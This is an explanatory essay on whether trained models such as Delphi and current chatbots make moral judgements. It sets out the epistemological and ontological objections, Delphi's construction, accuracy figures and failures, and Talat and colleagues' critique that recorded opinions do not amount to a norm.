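# Objections to Eliciting Moral Judgements from Machine Learning Systems

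## What it means to ask a trained model for a moral judgement

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions about as readily as questions about cooking. Researchers have also built models mainly to answer moral questions. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone should treat the answers as moral judgements, or as good guidance, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing such an answer is.

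A user might ask a model, "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages?", and the model might reply that it is, because it betrays the partner's trust. This reply is a *verdict*, meaning text in which a system calls an act right, wrong, acceptable and so on. *Eliciting* a verdict means getting a system to produce one, either by training it to do so or just by asking.

When a trained model calls an act wrong, its verdict might be a prediction that certain people would call the act wrong if asked, which can be checked by asking them. It might instead be a statement about what is right, which no poll would settle. Or it might come from a *moral judgement* that the system itself holds, meaning the state or act of taking something to be right or wrong, as a person does. There is disagreement about what that state requires.

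The same answer can be right on one reading and wrong on another. If a model were trained on the opinions of a town where nearly everyone thinks a husband may open his wife's letters, "It's fine" would accurately predict what the town thinks, but most readers will think it false as a claim about what husbands may do. Neither fact would show whether the model holds any view of its own.

A looser use of the phrase also causes confusion. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that people who work on machine ethics often call any output with moral stakes a "moral judgment", including a risk score, a medical diagnosis or a driving decision. Whether to trust machines with those tasks is a fair question, but a program can produce a risk score without using the idea of wrongness. Sparks uses the phrase only for judgements whose content is moral, and the dispute about verdicts is about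 those judgements.

### How a model comes to give verdicts

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text with pieces hidden, usually the next word. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the hidden piece a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model can continue text plausibly. Because the training text contains a lot of praise, blame and requests for advice, the model can already produce moral-sounding sentences at this stage.

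One way to get verdicts from it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller collection of examples chosen for a purpose. Here each example pairs a described situation with a human judgement, such as "reading your partner's messages" with "it's wrong". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a system called Delphi this way, from a collection of 1.7 million judgements. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, who criticise the project, write down the quantity that such training presumably minimises:

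$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ is a described situation, $j_n$ is the judgement a person gave of it, and $p(j_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that judgement given the situation. The sum runs over all $N$ pairs. Each term is a penalty that is zero if the model assigns the recorded judgement a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

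The training objective rewards a model for matching the spread of answers that people gave, regardless of whether those answers were right. Suppose 100 people judged the case of the partner's messages, and 70 wrote "wrong" while 30 wrote "fine". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of $q$, its total penalty is $-70\log q - 30\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A model that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.99 would incur more than twice that penalty (about 1.39 per answer, against 0.61), even if reading the messages is certainly wrong.

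Talat and colleagues conclude that even a good model of this kind could at best reproduce what a poll of the people who supplied the data would have found at the time they supplied it. For situations that nobody labelled, the model has to generalise, and it may not do so as those people would. If the system prints only its most likely answer, a 70 to 30 split appears to the user as a flat "it's wrong".

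The other way to get a verdict is to ask a general-purpose model. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that they had not fine-tuned on moral examples. In some runs they put 3 or 30 worked examples before the question. In others they gave no examples and took the candidate label to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its verdict, so the model did not write an answer.

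Current chatbots go through much more training before release. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the document to generate training data for later models, including conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the company's formal framework for its own models' behaviour.

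When a chatbot like Claude judges the partner's messages, its verdict is shaped by a vast body of human text, a company's account of good character, and examples that another model wrote and ranked. The verdict therefore doesn't predict the answers of any single population. Treating verdicts as survey results is fairly reasonable for Delphi but much less so for a chatbot, unless the user asks for a survey result ("What would most Danes say?").

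Anthropic aims to give Claude good values rather than have it survey moral opinion. Askell and colleagues use "good values" to mean "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them, and expressly not a fixed set of correct values. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the constitution, quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving the hard philosophical questions. This comes close to hoping for a system that holds moral judgements of its own. Training may not produce such a system, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

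### Opinions about right and wrong

A *descriptive claim* is about what people do or think, including what they think is wrong. A *normative claim* is about what ought to be done or what is good. Jiang and colleagues give a neat pair: "people think abandoning babies is bad" is descriptive, and "abandoning babies is bad" is normative. (Social scientists also use "normative" for whatever most people in a population do. Smoking indoors was once normative in that sense.)

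Jiang and colleagues want readers to take Delphi's outputs as descriptive, like the results of the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues answer that a system which outputs "it's wrong" has produced a normative claim, whatever its builders intended. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Jiang and colleagues are right that the training data can inform the model only of people's moral opinions. But somebody who reads "it's wrong" will take it as a moral claim, as Talat and colleagues argue, because it omits the words "70 per cent of respondents said" that a survey would include.

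David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" without another "ought". If 70 of 100 people call an act wrong, it doesn't follow that the act is wrong without an added premise such as "these people are usually right about such things", which further polling can't establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes a similar gap between non-biological premises and biological conclusions, and nobody infers from it that biology is impossible. The gap Hume described shows that moral claims need support from other moral claims, but leaves open whether they can have it.

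### What a verdict could be right about

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any are true. Its main positions differ over what, if anything, a moral judgement could be right about.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist might say, for example, that reading your partner's messages would be wrong even if every couple approved of it. Some philosophers use the term more broadly, for the view that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that some of them succeed. Error theorists agree that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but they think there are no moral facts, so "snooping is wrong" is not true.

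According to *constructivism*, moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. For example, snooping might be wrong because people drawing up rules for couples would forbid it if they didn't know which partner they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes how the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes her view from realism. She thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, while her realist opponents think the procedures are correct because they track answers that exist independently.

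*Relativism* makes moral truth relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example "Polygamy is morally wrong", which may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. People easily confuse relativism with the descriptive claim that societies disagree deeply about morals, which a realist can accept. Of all these views, relativism is probably the most favourable to prediction, because if a group's convictions determine what is wrong for that group, a model that predicts those convictions well is close to judging correctly.

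*Expressivism* is the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. On this view, saying "Snooping is wrong" is rather like booing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that booing reports nothing, unlike saying "I dislike this", which reports a dislike and can be false.

*Motivational internalism* is a view about the person who judges. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* gives a simple version: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it. On this view, someone who calls snooping wrong and then scrolls through the phone without any reluctance did not sincerely judge it wrong. Critics reply that a person can be so depressed, weak-willed or evil that she sees what is right and is not motivated to do it.

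### The two objections

The *epistemological objection* is that neither a system's training nor the tests that people run on it give grounds to think its verdicts correct. In outline:

1. Nobody should accept a verdict as moral knowledge without grounds for thinking that the system's verdicts tend to be correct.
2. Training rewards the system for matching judgements that people recorded, or answers that its developers prefer.
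3. The usual tests compare its verdicts with standards that people chose, mostly further human judgements.
4. Matching any of these is not, by itself, a ground for thinking a verdict correct.
5. So neither the training nor the tests give anyone grounds to accept the system's verdicts as moral knowledge.

The claims about training and testing are fairly safe for a system like Delphi. Jiang and colleagues tested it mainly against annotators' judgements, and also against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The argument depends mostly on the claim that matching people's judgements is no evidence of being right. Jiang and colleagues mention, without endorsing, the possible reply that the average of many people's moral opinions might approach the truth, as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar does. But averaging helps when errors roughly cancel out,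 and whole societies have erred in the same direction about slavery.

The *ontological objection* is that the system lacks something without which there is no moral judgement:

1. Nobody makes a moral judgement without having X.
2. A trained model lacks X.
3. So no moral judgement lies behind a trained model's verdict.

The argument is valid but incomplete until somebody says what X is. An internalist can say that X includes motivation. Talat and colleagues take X to be agency, which they think anyone needs to take part in moral debate and to answer for a decision. For Sparks, X is the ability to step back from one's own motives and ask whether acting on them would be good. Sparks argues that neither a system that has learnt to predict human moral judgements nor one that pursues a fixed reward does this.

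These versions can fail independently. If internalism is false, a critic who relied on motivation needs a new premise, but the point about answering for decisions is unaffected. The versions also differ in scope. Sparks sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgement are impossible, so Sparks's version is an objection to particular ways of building machines, not to machines in general.

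### Why the objections are independent

Suppose a box has a red lamp that lights if and only if the act described to it is wrong. The box has a record of thousands of cases, including many in which its owners first disputed the lamp and later came to agree with it for reasons independent of the lamp. They would have good grounds to rely on the box, and the epistemological objection would fail. Yet the box might not be making judgements at all, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire without being afraid of it.

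An eighteenth-century magistrate might sincerely believe, after reflection, that slavery is just, act on that belief, and defend it to anyone who asks. He makes moral judgements by any of the standards above, but his judgements about slavery are terrible. Sparks makes the general point that being able to make moral judgements does not guarantee getting them right. A machine could likewise meet every requirement of the ontological objection and still make moral judgements that nobody should trust.

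This affects what counts as a reply to an objection. A better test score might bring a model closer to the box with the lamp, but it would not show that the model makes moral judgements. Finding something like motivation inside the model would not change the quality of its verdicts.

The two questions are logically independent, but they may be harder to separate in practice. Sparks argues that a general-purpose system needs moral judgement to behave well at all. Any fixed goal can lead to disaster when a capable system pursues it, even the goal of satisfying human preferences, because people can prefer dreadful things. If that is right, the box is conceivable, but no machine will be reliable across as wide a range of cases unless it can consider whether its own goal is good.

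Expressivism raises a different difficulty. If moral sentences express attitudes, then a lamp with no attitude behind it expresses nothing, and it is unclear what it would mean for the lamp to be "correct". Some expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, try to explain why people may still treat moral judgements as true or false even though these judgements describe no facts. Such an expressivist can call the lamp reliable, but in doing so would express their own moral attitudes towards the acts it picks out.

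## The case for training machines to predict moral judgements

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Its builders can defend it without settling whether it makes moral judgements. They mainly claim that a machine can learn to predict people's moral judgements, and that AI systems with access to these predictions would do less harm than systems without them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues announced the system in *Delphi* (2021), which they later rewrote as *Can Machines Learn Morality?* The most recent account is their *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

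### Why anyone would want such predictions

Software already screens job applicants and steers cars, and millions of people use chatbots' answers when making decisions. Jiang and colleagues argue that regulation and human supervision can't fully keep up with systems this fast, numerous and complex, so the systems themselves need some information about human values. The 2021 paper adds that an army may refuse to slow its weapons for human oversight if its enemy doesn't slow its own. These are reasons to build some moral check into the machine, but they don't establish which kind.

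Jiang and colleagues think that written moral rules fail in real cases. "Do not kill" needs exceptions for self-defence and for mosquitoes. When someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people, and neither rule settles which takes priority. Jiang and colleagues compare this with the early decades of AI, when programmers tried to write intelligence down as logical rules and got brittle programs. Modern systems learn patterns from many examples, and the hope is that they can learn the exceptions to moral rules in the same way.

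In the rewritten paper, Jiang and colleagues said that AI, at least in its current form, could not follow abstract directives. That part of the argument is out of date, since Anthropic now trains Claude partly on its written constitution and chatbots routinely follow fairly abstract instructions. But a list of principles still rarely settles how much weight each one should get in a particular case, and examples may provide that information.

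Jiang and colleagues also argue that scientists alone shouldn't write the rules, because they would be imposing their own values on everyone who uses the system. Learning from many people's judgements of simple, familiar situations reduces the researchers' influence. Jiang and colleagues admit that some influence remains, because researchers still choose the situations and the people.

It also gives the people who label the data a lot of influence. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires about morality through its public website. Delphi's answers put more weight on personal autonomy than on community or religion, and more on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. Younger Americans tend to put autonomy first, and American liberals tend to stress care and fairness. Crowdworkers on Amazon's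 Mechanical Turk, where much of Delphi's data came from, are on average younger and more liberal than the US population. The method was rough. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire, so Fraser and colleagues had to score how consistently it rejected mildly opposed versions. Still, one would expect this result if the crowd's values had largely replaced the researchers'.

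### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. An investigator would collect many people's judgements on many moral cases and look for general principles that account for the judgements they share. The investigator could then apply those principles to new cases. Rawls never carried out the procedure. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the same procedure on a scale that was not feasible in 1951, with a neural network finding the patterns.

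Delphi differs from Rawls's procedure in two ways. Rawls wanted principles that a reader could inspect and dispute, whereas Delphi stores whatever it has learnt in billions of numbers. Rawls also restricted the procedure to competent judges, meaning informed, reasonable and sympathetic people, and to judgements they had made carefully and with nothing to gain. Paid crowdworkers labelling one-line descriptions probably do not meet that standard. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in studies of this kind. Such stability only slightly supports relying on crowdworkers' judgements, because prejudices can also be stable.

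By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls held that ethical theory has to "work from both ends". Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose someone accepts the principle "never lie" but judges that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. She might add an exception to the principle. If she also feels that her daughters should inherit less than her sons, but can find no principle she accepts to justify it, she might give up that judgement. She goes back and forth until her principles and her judgements about cases fit together.

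Delphi's defenders therefore see an apparent weakness as one stage of a longer process. A model that learns from crowdworkers will learn any prejudice they share, and principles of justice then have to correct it. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a foundation for later work that might complete both sides of reflective equilibrium, which Delphi itself doesn't do.

Talat and colleagues also object that conflicting moral judgements can't be combined into one norm. Jiang and colleagues use Rawls to reply that a finished moral theory must be consistent, but the judgements it starts from need not be. Scientists, after all, build consistent theories from measurements that disagree. This seems right about Rawls's method. But in that method someone resolves conflicts by considering reasons, whereas ordinary training favours the more common judgement, whether or not the people who gave it had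 a good reason.

### How the researchers built Delphi

Delphi is built on UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had been trained further on questions about everyday common sense. Jiang and colleagues chose UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing something about electricity. However, a version of Delphi that they built directly from T5 scored almost the same.

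They then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they assembled from existing datasets. About 87% of it is derived from one dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers read about 104,000 situations from places such as Reddit forums and the "Dear Abby" advice column. The crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues split each rule into an action and a judgement, then made further examples by adding the original situation as context, turning statements into questions and varying the grammar. They also reversed rules semi-automatically, so that Delphi would learn to reject statements like "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Because many of the 1.7 million examples are variations on the same rules, they rest on far fewer separate human judgements.

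The finished model takes a short description and returns a label (positive, negative, or "discretionary" for matters of individual choice) and a phrase such as "it's rude". If a user enters a moral statement instead, it returns agreement or disagreement and a matching phrase.

### How well it predicts

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of the Norm Bank items that they had kept out of training. OpenAI's GPT models scored between 60.2% and 79.5% without worked examples. The table also shows results on 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves.

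| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Norm Bank items | 259 composed situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | none (trained on the Norm Bank) | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% | not reported |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% | not reported |

Much stronger models have long since replaced all three GPT models, so these scores don't show how well a current chatbot would do. The comparison also favoured Delphi from the start, because Delphi had trained on well over a million examples from the same collection and had learnt its labels and phrasing, while GPT-4 had to guess them. GPT-3's score rose by more than 20 points when it was given 30 examples. Without any, it did worse on described situations (52.3%) than a program that always gives the most common label (66.1%). A score below that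 baseline is more likely to come from a failure in the method of asking than from moral ignorance.

The figures also mix two measures. Delphi's 92.8% equals the average of two human ratings in the rewritten 2021 paper (91.2% for described situations and 94.3% for statements), for which three crowdworkers per item judged whether Delphi's phrase was plausible. GPT-3's 60.2% equals the average of two automatic scores for choosing the right label. Mixing the measures doesn't exaggerate Delphi's lead, because Delphi did even better on the automatic scores. But those scores count "positive" and "discretionary" as one class. When Delphi had to distinguish all three labels, it was right about 80% of the time.

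Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need explicit moral teaching from a large "moral textbook" like the Norm Bank. But one of their own experiments suggests that the textbook's size is less important. Accuracy reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, compared with 93.2% with all of it. The remaining 99.9% roughly halved the error rate, a useful improvement, but T5 had probably already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

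The 259 composed situations are a better test of the claim that examples can teach exceptions. The researchers took a simple action and added or changed its context. Delphi's output for "killing a bear" was "it's wrong", for killing one to save a child "it's okay", and for killing one to please a child "it's wrong". Both Delphi and GPT-3 gave negative verdicts on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's changed when the person mowing lived in the middle of nowhere. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1 points, but this compares it with GPT-3 given 30 examples. GPT-3 did slightly better with 3 examples, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points. When added context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction, though they matched in both direction and size only 74.5% of the time.

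### Failures that the builders concede

Delphi's verdict on "performing genocide" was "wrong", but on performing genocide "if it creates jobs" it was "okay". Jiang and colleagues explain that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can flip a verdict. This explanation is plausible, but it also casts some doubt on what Delphi's correct verdicts show. "To save a child" often accompanies good actions too, so a model that had only learnt which phrases soften a verdict could give the right answer about killing a bear to save a child and still make the genocide error.

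Other failures look like plain inconsistency. Delphi rated practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and torturing a cat "okay" if nobody saw it. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, found that it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable, but not $15 billion. An earlier version had rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as wrong.

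Delphi was also inconsistent in its accuracy about customs outside the United States. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct, but as okay in Qatar, which they count as an error. It rated eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. The labellers were mostly educated, white Americans, so these errors are unsurprising, and more data from elsewhere might fix them. The genocide verdict is harder to blame on the labellers, since hardly any of them would have agreed with it.

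### Adding written principles

To correct such errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral principles. The principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of "common morality", the system that Gert thought most thoughtful people implicitly use, and they include rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. For an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child", the hybrid works as follows:

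1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the event, and a parser splits it into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the event, on each paraphrase and on each part. Each verdict is positive, neutral or negative.
3. COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million items of common-sense knowledge, lists likely causes, effects and intentions. The program counts morally important terms in these lists and applies hand-written rules based on Gert's principles. If an event suggests protecting life more strongly than killing, for example, a rule returns "neutral". Each rule adds a verdict of its own.
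4. The program links every pair of verdicts that conflict logically.
5. A solver picks the set of verdicts to keep, and the majority among those becomes the final answer.

The solver maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \quad \text{where } x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the solver keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it discards it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that verdict. The second sum runs over the conflicting pairs. All the variables are 0 or 1, so $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the solver discards at least one verdict of the pair. Keeping a verdict therefore adds its weight to the total, and removing a conflict adds one point. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the written rules have a weight of 1.

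Suppose one of Delphi's weight-3 verdicts conflicts with $n$ rule verdicts, which agree with each other. Keeping all the verdicts scores $3 + n$, and so does discarding all the rule verdicts. Discarding Delphi's verdict scores $2n$, which is higher only if $n$ is at least 4. Under this formula, the principles that Jiang and colleagues call "top-down constraints" work more like extra votes, which Delphi's verdict can outweigh.

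The hybrid was modestly more accurate than Delphi, by 3.7 percentage points, on difficult, morally charged questions from users of the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its bigger advantage may be that a person can look at the network of verdicts, see which one produced the answer, and change a rule. But this means researchers are choosing principles again, which learning from examples was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues say they don't endorse Gert's theory and that other rules could replace it, but whoever deploys such a system still has to choose some.

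They also tried a method without written rules. They selected about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections roughly halved its errors on a test about human rights. The crowdworkers still made the judgements, but the researchers chose the questions, guided by their concern for justice.

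### Examples that represent moral theories

Moral theory can also enter through the training examples. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset with separate parts for justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. According to Jiang and colleagues, the items on justice, duties and virtues come in groups of four or five near-identical cases, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. This makes it harder to score well by reacting to a single word.

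The short everyday cases in ETHICS are part of the Norm Bank. For each of the other parts, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 training examples and compared it with T5 and UNICORN after the same training. Delphi beat the better of the two on every part, by a relative margin of 2.5% to 100.9%. Some of the baselines were very low (T5 scored 1.6% on one part), so the largest gains are less impressive than they sound. The results still suggest that practice on everyday judgements helps a model learn to apply particular theories.

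Hendrycks and colleagues left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Defenders see this as a strength, because it weakens the complaint that nobody can say whose morality the labels represent. If a model can't tell that an obviously cruel act is wrong, that is a serious fault on almost any moral view. However, a high score is little evidence of how a model would judge disputed cases, which are often the ones people want advice about.

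### What the builders say Delphi is for

In their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues presented machine ethics as "endowing machines with the ability to make moral decisions in real-world situations" and described the Norm Bank as a repository of knowledge about right and wrong. They already said in the same paper that they were describing people's judgements, not modelling moral truths.

By 2025, Jiang and colleagues described Delphi more narrowly, as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants". They wrote that it is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and they leave theorists and society to debate whether a successor should ever give moral advice. Some of the older language remains, including the "moral textbook" and a model's "moral sense". But the narrower claim is much easier to support with the same evidence, since agreement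 with crowdworkers directly measures how well a system predicts their judgements.

Their view of written principles changed too. The 2021 paper called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to complex real-life situations. Allen and Karlan criticized the paper for ignoring two decades of work on combining rules with learning, including arguments that neither is enough alone. The later papers cite *Moral Machines*, an earlier book on the subject that Allen co-wrote, and also say that both are needed.

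### Whether safe machines need morality

In *Making moral machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2020) argue that researchers should continue developing *artificial moral agents*, a more ambitious goal than predicting moral judgements. They define these agents as systems that take in information about a situation, make ethical judgements about it and act on those judgements without human direction at the time. Their definition covers software advisers and chatbots as well as robots, and it doesn't require consciousness.

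Formosa and Ryan distinguish artificial moral agents from machines that are merely safe. A kettle with a circuit breaker switches itself off if it draws too much current, and a cash machine gives out the right amount of money, but neither contains any representation of ethics. An artificial moral agent does, and it can adjust to situations its designers didn't foresee. They think a neural network trained on ethical data might qualify. They also describe a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They call this design crude and say engineers could probably build it already.

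One objection is that nobody can define ethics precisely enough for a computer. Supporters of this training reply that nobody could write down how to play Go expertly either, yet programs learnt to do it. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a Go program can use the rules of the game to check whether it won, while a moral learner has no comparable rule for checking its verdicts.

Talat and colleagues question the need for moral machines. Seat belts make cars safer without moral reasoning, so AI systems' potential for harm is not by itself a reason to teach them morality. Formosa and Ryan agree that everyone should want safe and reliable machines, but disagree about whether safety features are enough. The answer probably depends on how well designers can foresee the dangers. A seat belt guards against one well-understood event, but a chatbot may receive requests that nobody anticipated.

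Even so, an unpredictable environment doesn't show that a machine must be a moral agent. Delphi was more successful as a component of other systems. After training on small samples of labelled posts, it detected hate speech better than the models that Jiang and colleagues compared it with. They also used it to choose among sentences that another model had written for a story, and readers rated the resulting stories as kinder and no worse written. In both cases Delphi worked as a safety device, much as Talat and colleagues would want. Unlike a seat belt, though, it worked only because it had learnt what people find offensive or kind, and somebody had to decide whose opinions it would learn.

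## The objection that recorded opinions do not amount to a norm

About a month after Delphi went online, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised the premise of the whole project. In the 2022 version of the paper, Talat and colleagues extended the criticism to every system that generates moral verdicts from text, and called such systems unsafe "at any accuracy". Better test scores would therefore not answer them. In outline, they argue:

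1. A model that learns from recorded judgements learns, at best, what the people sampled would have said at the time.
2. A model that prints "it's wrong" issues a prescription, a claim about how people ought to act.
3. The fact that some people would say "it's wrong" does not by itself justify the prescription.
4. Nothing else in the training justifies it either.
5. So the training gives nobody a reason to accept the prescription.

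Even if the objection succeeds, the verdict may still be true, and a user may have other reasons to accept it. Delphi's builders agree with most of the argument. They say that they only predict opinions, and that treating those opinions as binding would take further arguments, which they don't offer. They mainly dispute the claim that printing a verdict amounts to telling users what to do.

### From 60 opinions to one verdict

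Suppose 100 annotators judge the case "skipping your brother's wedding because your ex-husband will be there", and 60 write "wrong" while 40 write "okay". The average training penalty is lowest when the model matches the annotators by giving "wrong" a probability of 0.6, but the system prints only "It's wrong".

Suppose the developers collect the labels again from another group, of whom 45 write "wrong" and 55 write "okay". The best value of $p$ is now 0.45, and the system prints "It's okay", although nothing about the wedding has changed. Both verdicts are accurate predictions of what each group would mostly say, but they conflict as claims about whether the woman may skip the wedding. A relativist could accept both if the two groups were different societies, but not if they were two batches of crowdworkers from the same website.

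A small sample can also reverse the majority view by chance. Delphi's builders checked its answers by having three crowdworkers judge each one and taking the majority verdict. If 60% of all crowdworkers would reject the answer "it's okay", the chance that at least two out of three accept it is $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3$, or about 35%. In a case as divided as the wedding, the builders would count the minority's answer as correct about a third of the time.

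Any rule that turns a percentage into a yes or no, including majority rule in elections, has a threshold where a small change reverses the answer. But voters use majority rule to decide what to do, and the losing side can still say the result was a mistake. Few people would think that a law becomes just when support for it rises from 49% to 51%.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. The system could print "about 60% of US crowdworkers would call this wrong", which nobody would mistake for a moral ruling. Jiang and colleagues list answers of this kind among their open questions. However, the woman still wouldn't know whether to go to the wedding, because she would have to decide how much the crowdworkers' opinion should count.

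### Whether a printed verdict prescribes

Talat and colleagues call verdicts "normative" in two senses. The first concerns meaning, since to call an act wrong is to rank a world in which people do it below one in which they don't. The second concerns effects, since Talat and colleagues also say that a model that gives such verdicts creates and reinforces norms.

Talat and colleagues support the point about meaning with the builders' own language. The Delphi paper described a "moral textbook" for machines, and they reply that a descriptive model doesn't need a textbook. They add that if the aim were to describe opinion, the builders should have compared Delphi with the usual tools, such as surveys and behavioural experiments. A better example, from the 2021 version of their paper, is that the Delphi paper's tables of sample outputs used bold type to mark those that three of its authors considered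 "approximately correct". If an output is a prediction of crowdworkers' answers, only those answers can show whether it is correct, and the authors' opinions are irrelevant.

Jiang and colleagues mostly answer the point about effects. Their comparison with the World Values Survey shows that one can report an opinion without endorsing it. It doesn't show that the report has no influence, and Jiang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most people try to avoid it.

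Even a small influence could add up if the system is retrained on later opinions. Suppose one in ten of the people who disagree change their minds each time it prints "It's wrong" about the wedding, and the developers then collect new labels. The 40 dissenters become 36, then about 32, and after ten rounds about 14, so the split goes from 60–40 to 86–14 without anyone hearing a new argument. The figure of one in ten is invented, and the real effect might be close to zero. But dissenters can at least see how many people agree with them when a survey prints the percentages, which they can't do when the system prints only "It's wrong".

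### Majorities and dissenters

A majority can also be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues give the example of Europe, where most people in some areas hold discriminatory views of Roma people. A model that predicted those views perfectly would give prejudiced verdicts, and more data from the same areas would increase its confidence in them without correcting the prejudice.

One reply is that moral opinion isn't as divided or arbitrary as this suggests. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between people's moral systems, and they hope that machines could learn what nearly everyone agrees on. That would help with the wedding problem, because a new sample wouldn't reverse a verdict that 99% of people share. It helps less with the worry about prejudice, because near-universal agreement has sometimes been wrong. Talat and colleagues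 quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody in one age could escape may seem absurd in a later one. They mention the defence of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth, and see no reason to expect that present opinions will fare better.

Talat and colleagues argue that slavery ended and attitudes to gay people improved partly because some people argued against the majority. They therefore think that ethics depends on debate and on people being able to contest the accepted view. They describe a norm derived from existing judgements as "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a way to take part or object.

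Suppose that 95 of 100 annotators in some past society call a relationship between two men "wrong" and five call it "okay". One of the 95 then reads a good argument and changes her mind. Under the training formula, the best value of $p$ drops from 0.95 to 0.94, just as it would if she had clicked "okay" by mistake. The printed verdict stays the same until at least 46 of the 95 have changed their minds. Jiang and colleagues say that developers should retrain the model as opinion shifts, but a retrained model only follows a change that people have already brought about.

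This is a good objection to using such a model as a moral authority, but it's less convincing as an objection to building one, because people can still argue with the majority opinion it predicts. A reformer might even use it to find out which prejudices are still common.

The argument also needs a standard other than majority opinion, and Talat and colleagues don't really defend one. They call anti-Roma discrimination unethical even where most people approve of it, yet they also say that morality, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single answer that anyone can verify. The two claims are compatible, for example if open debate is what makes a norm legitimate. But then they need to explain what to say when an open debate ends in a prejudiced conclusion.

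### Whether diverse data make a contradictory norm

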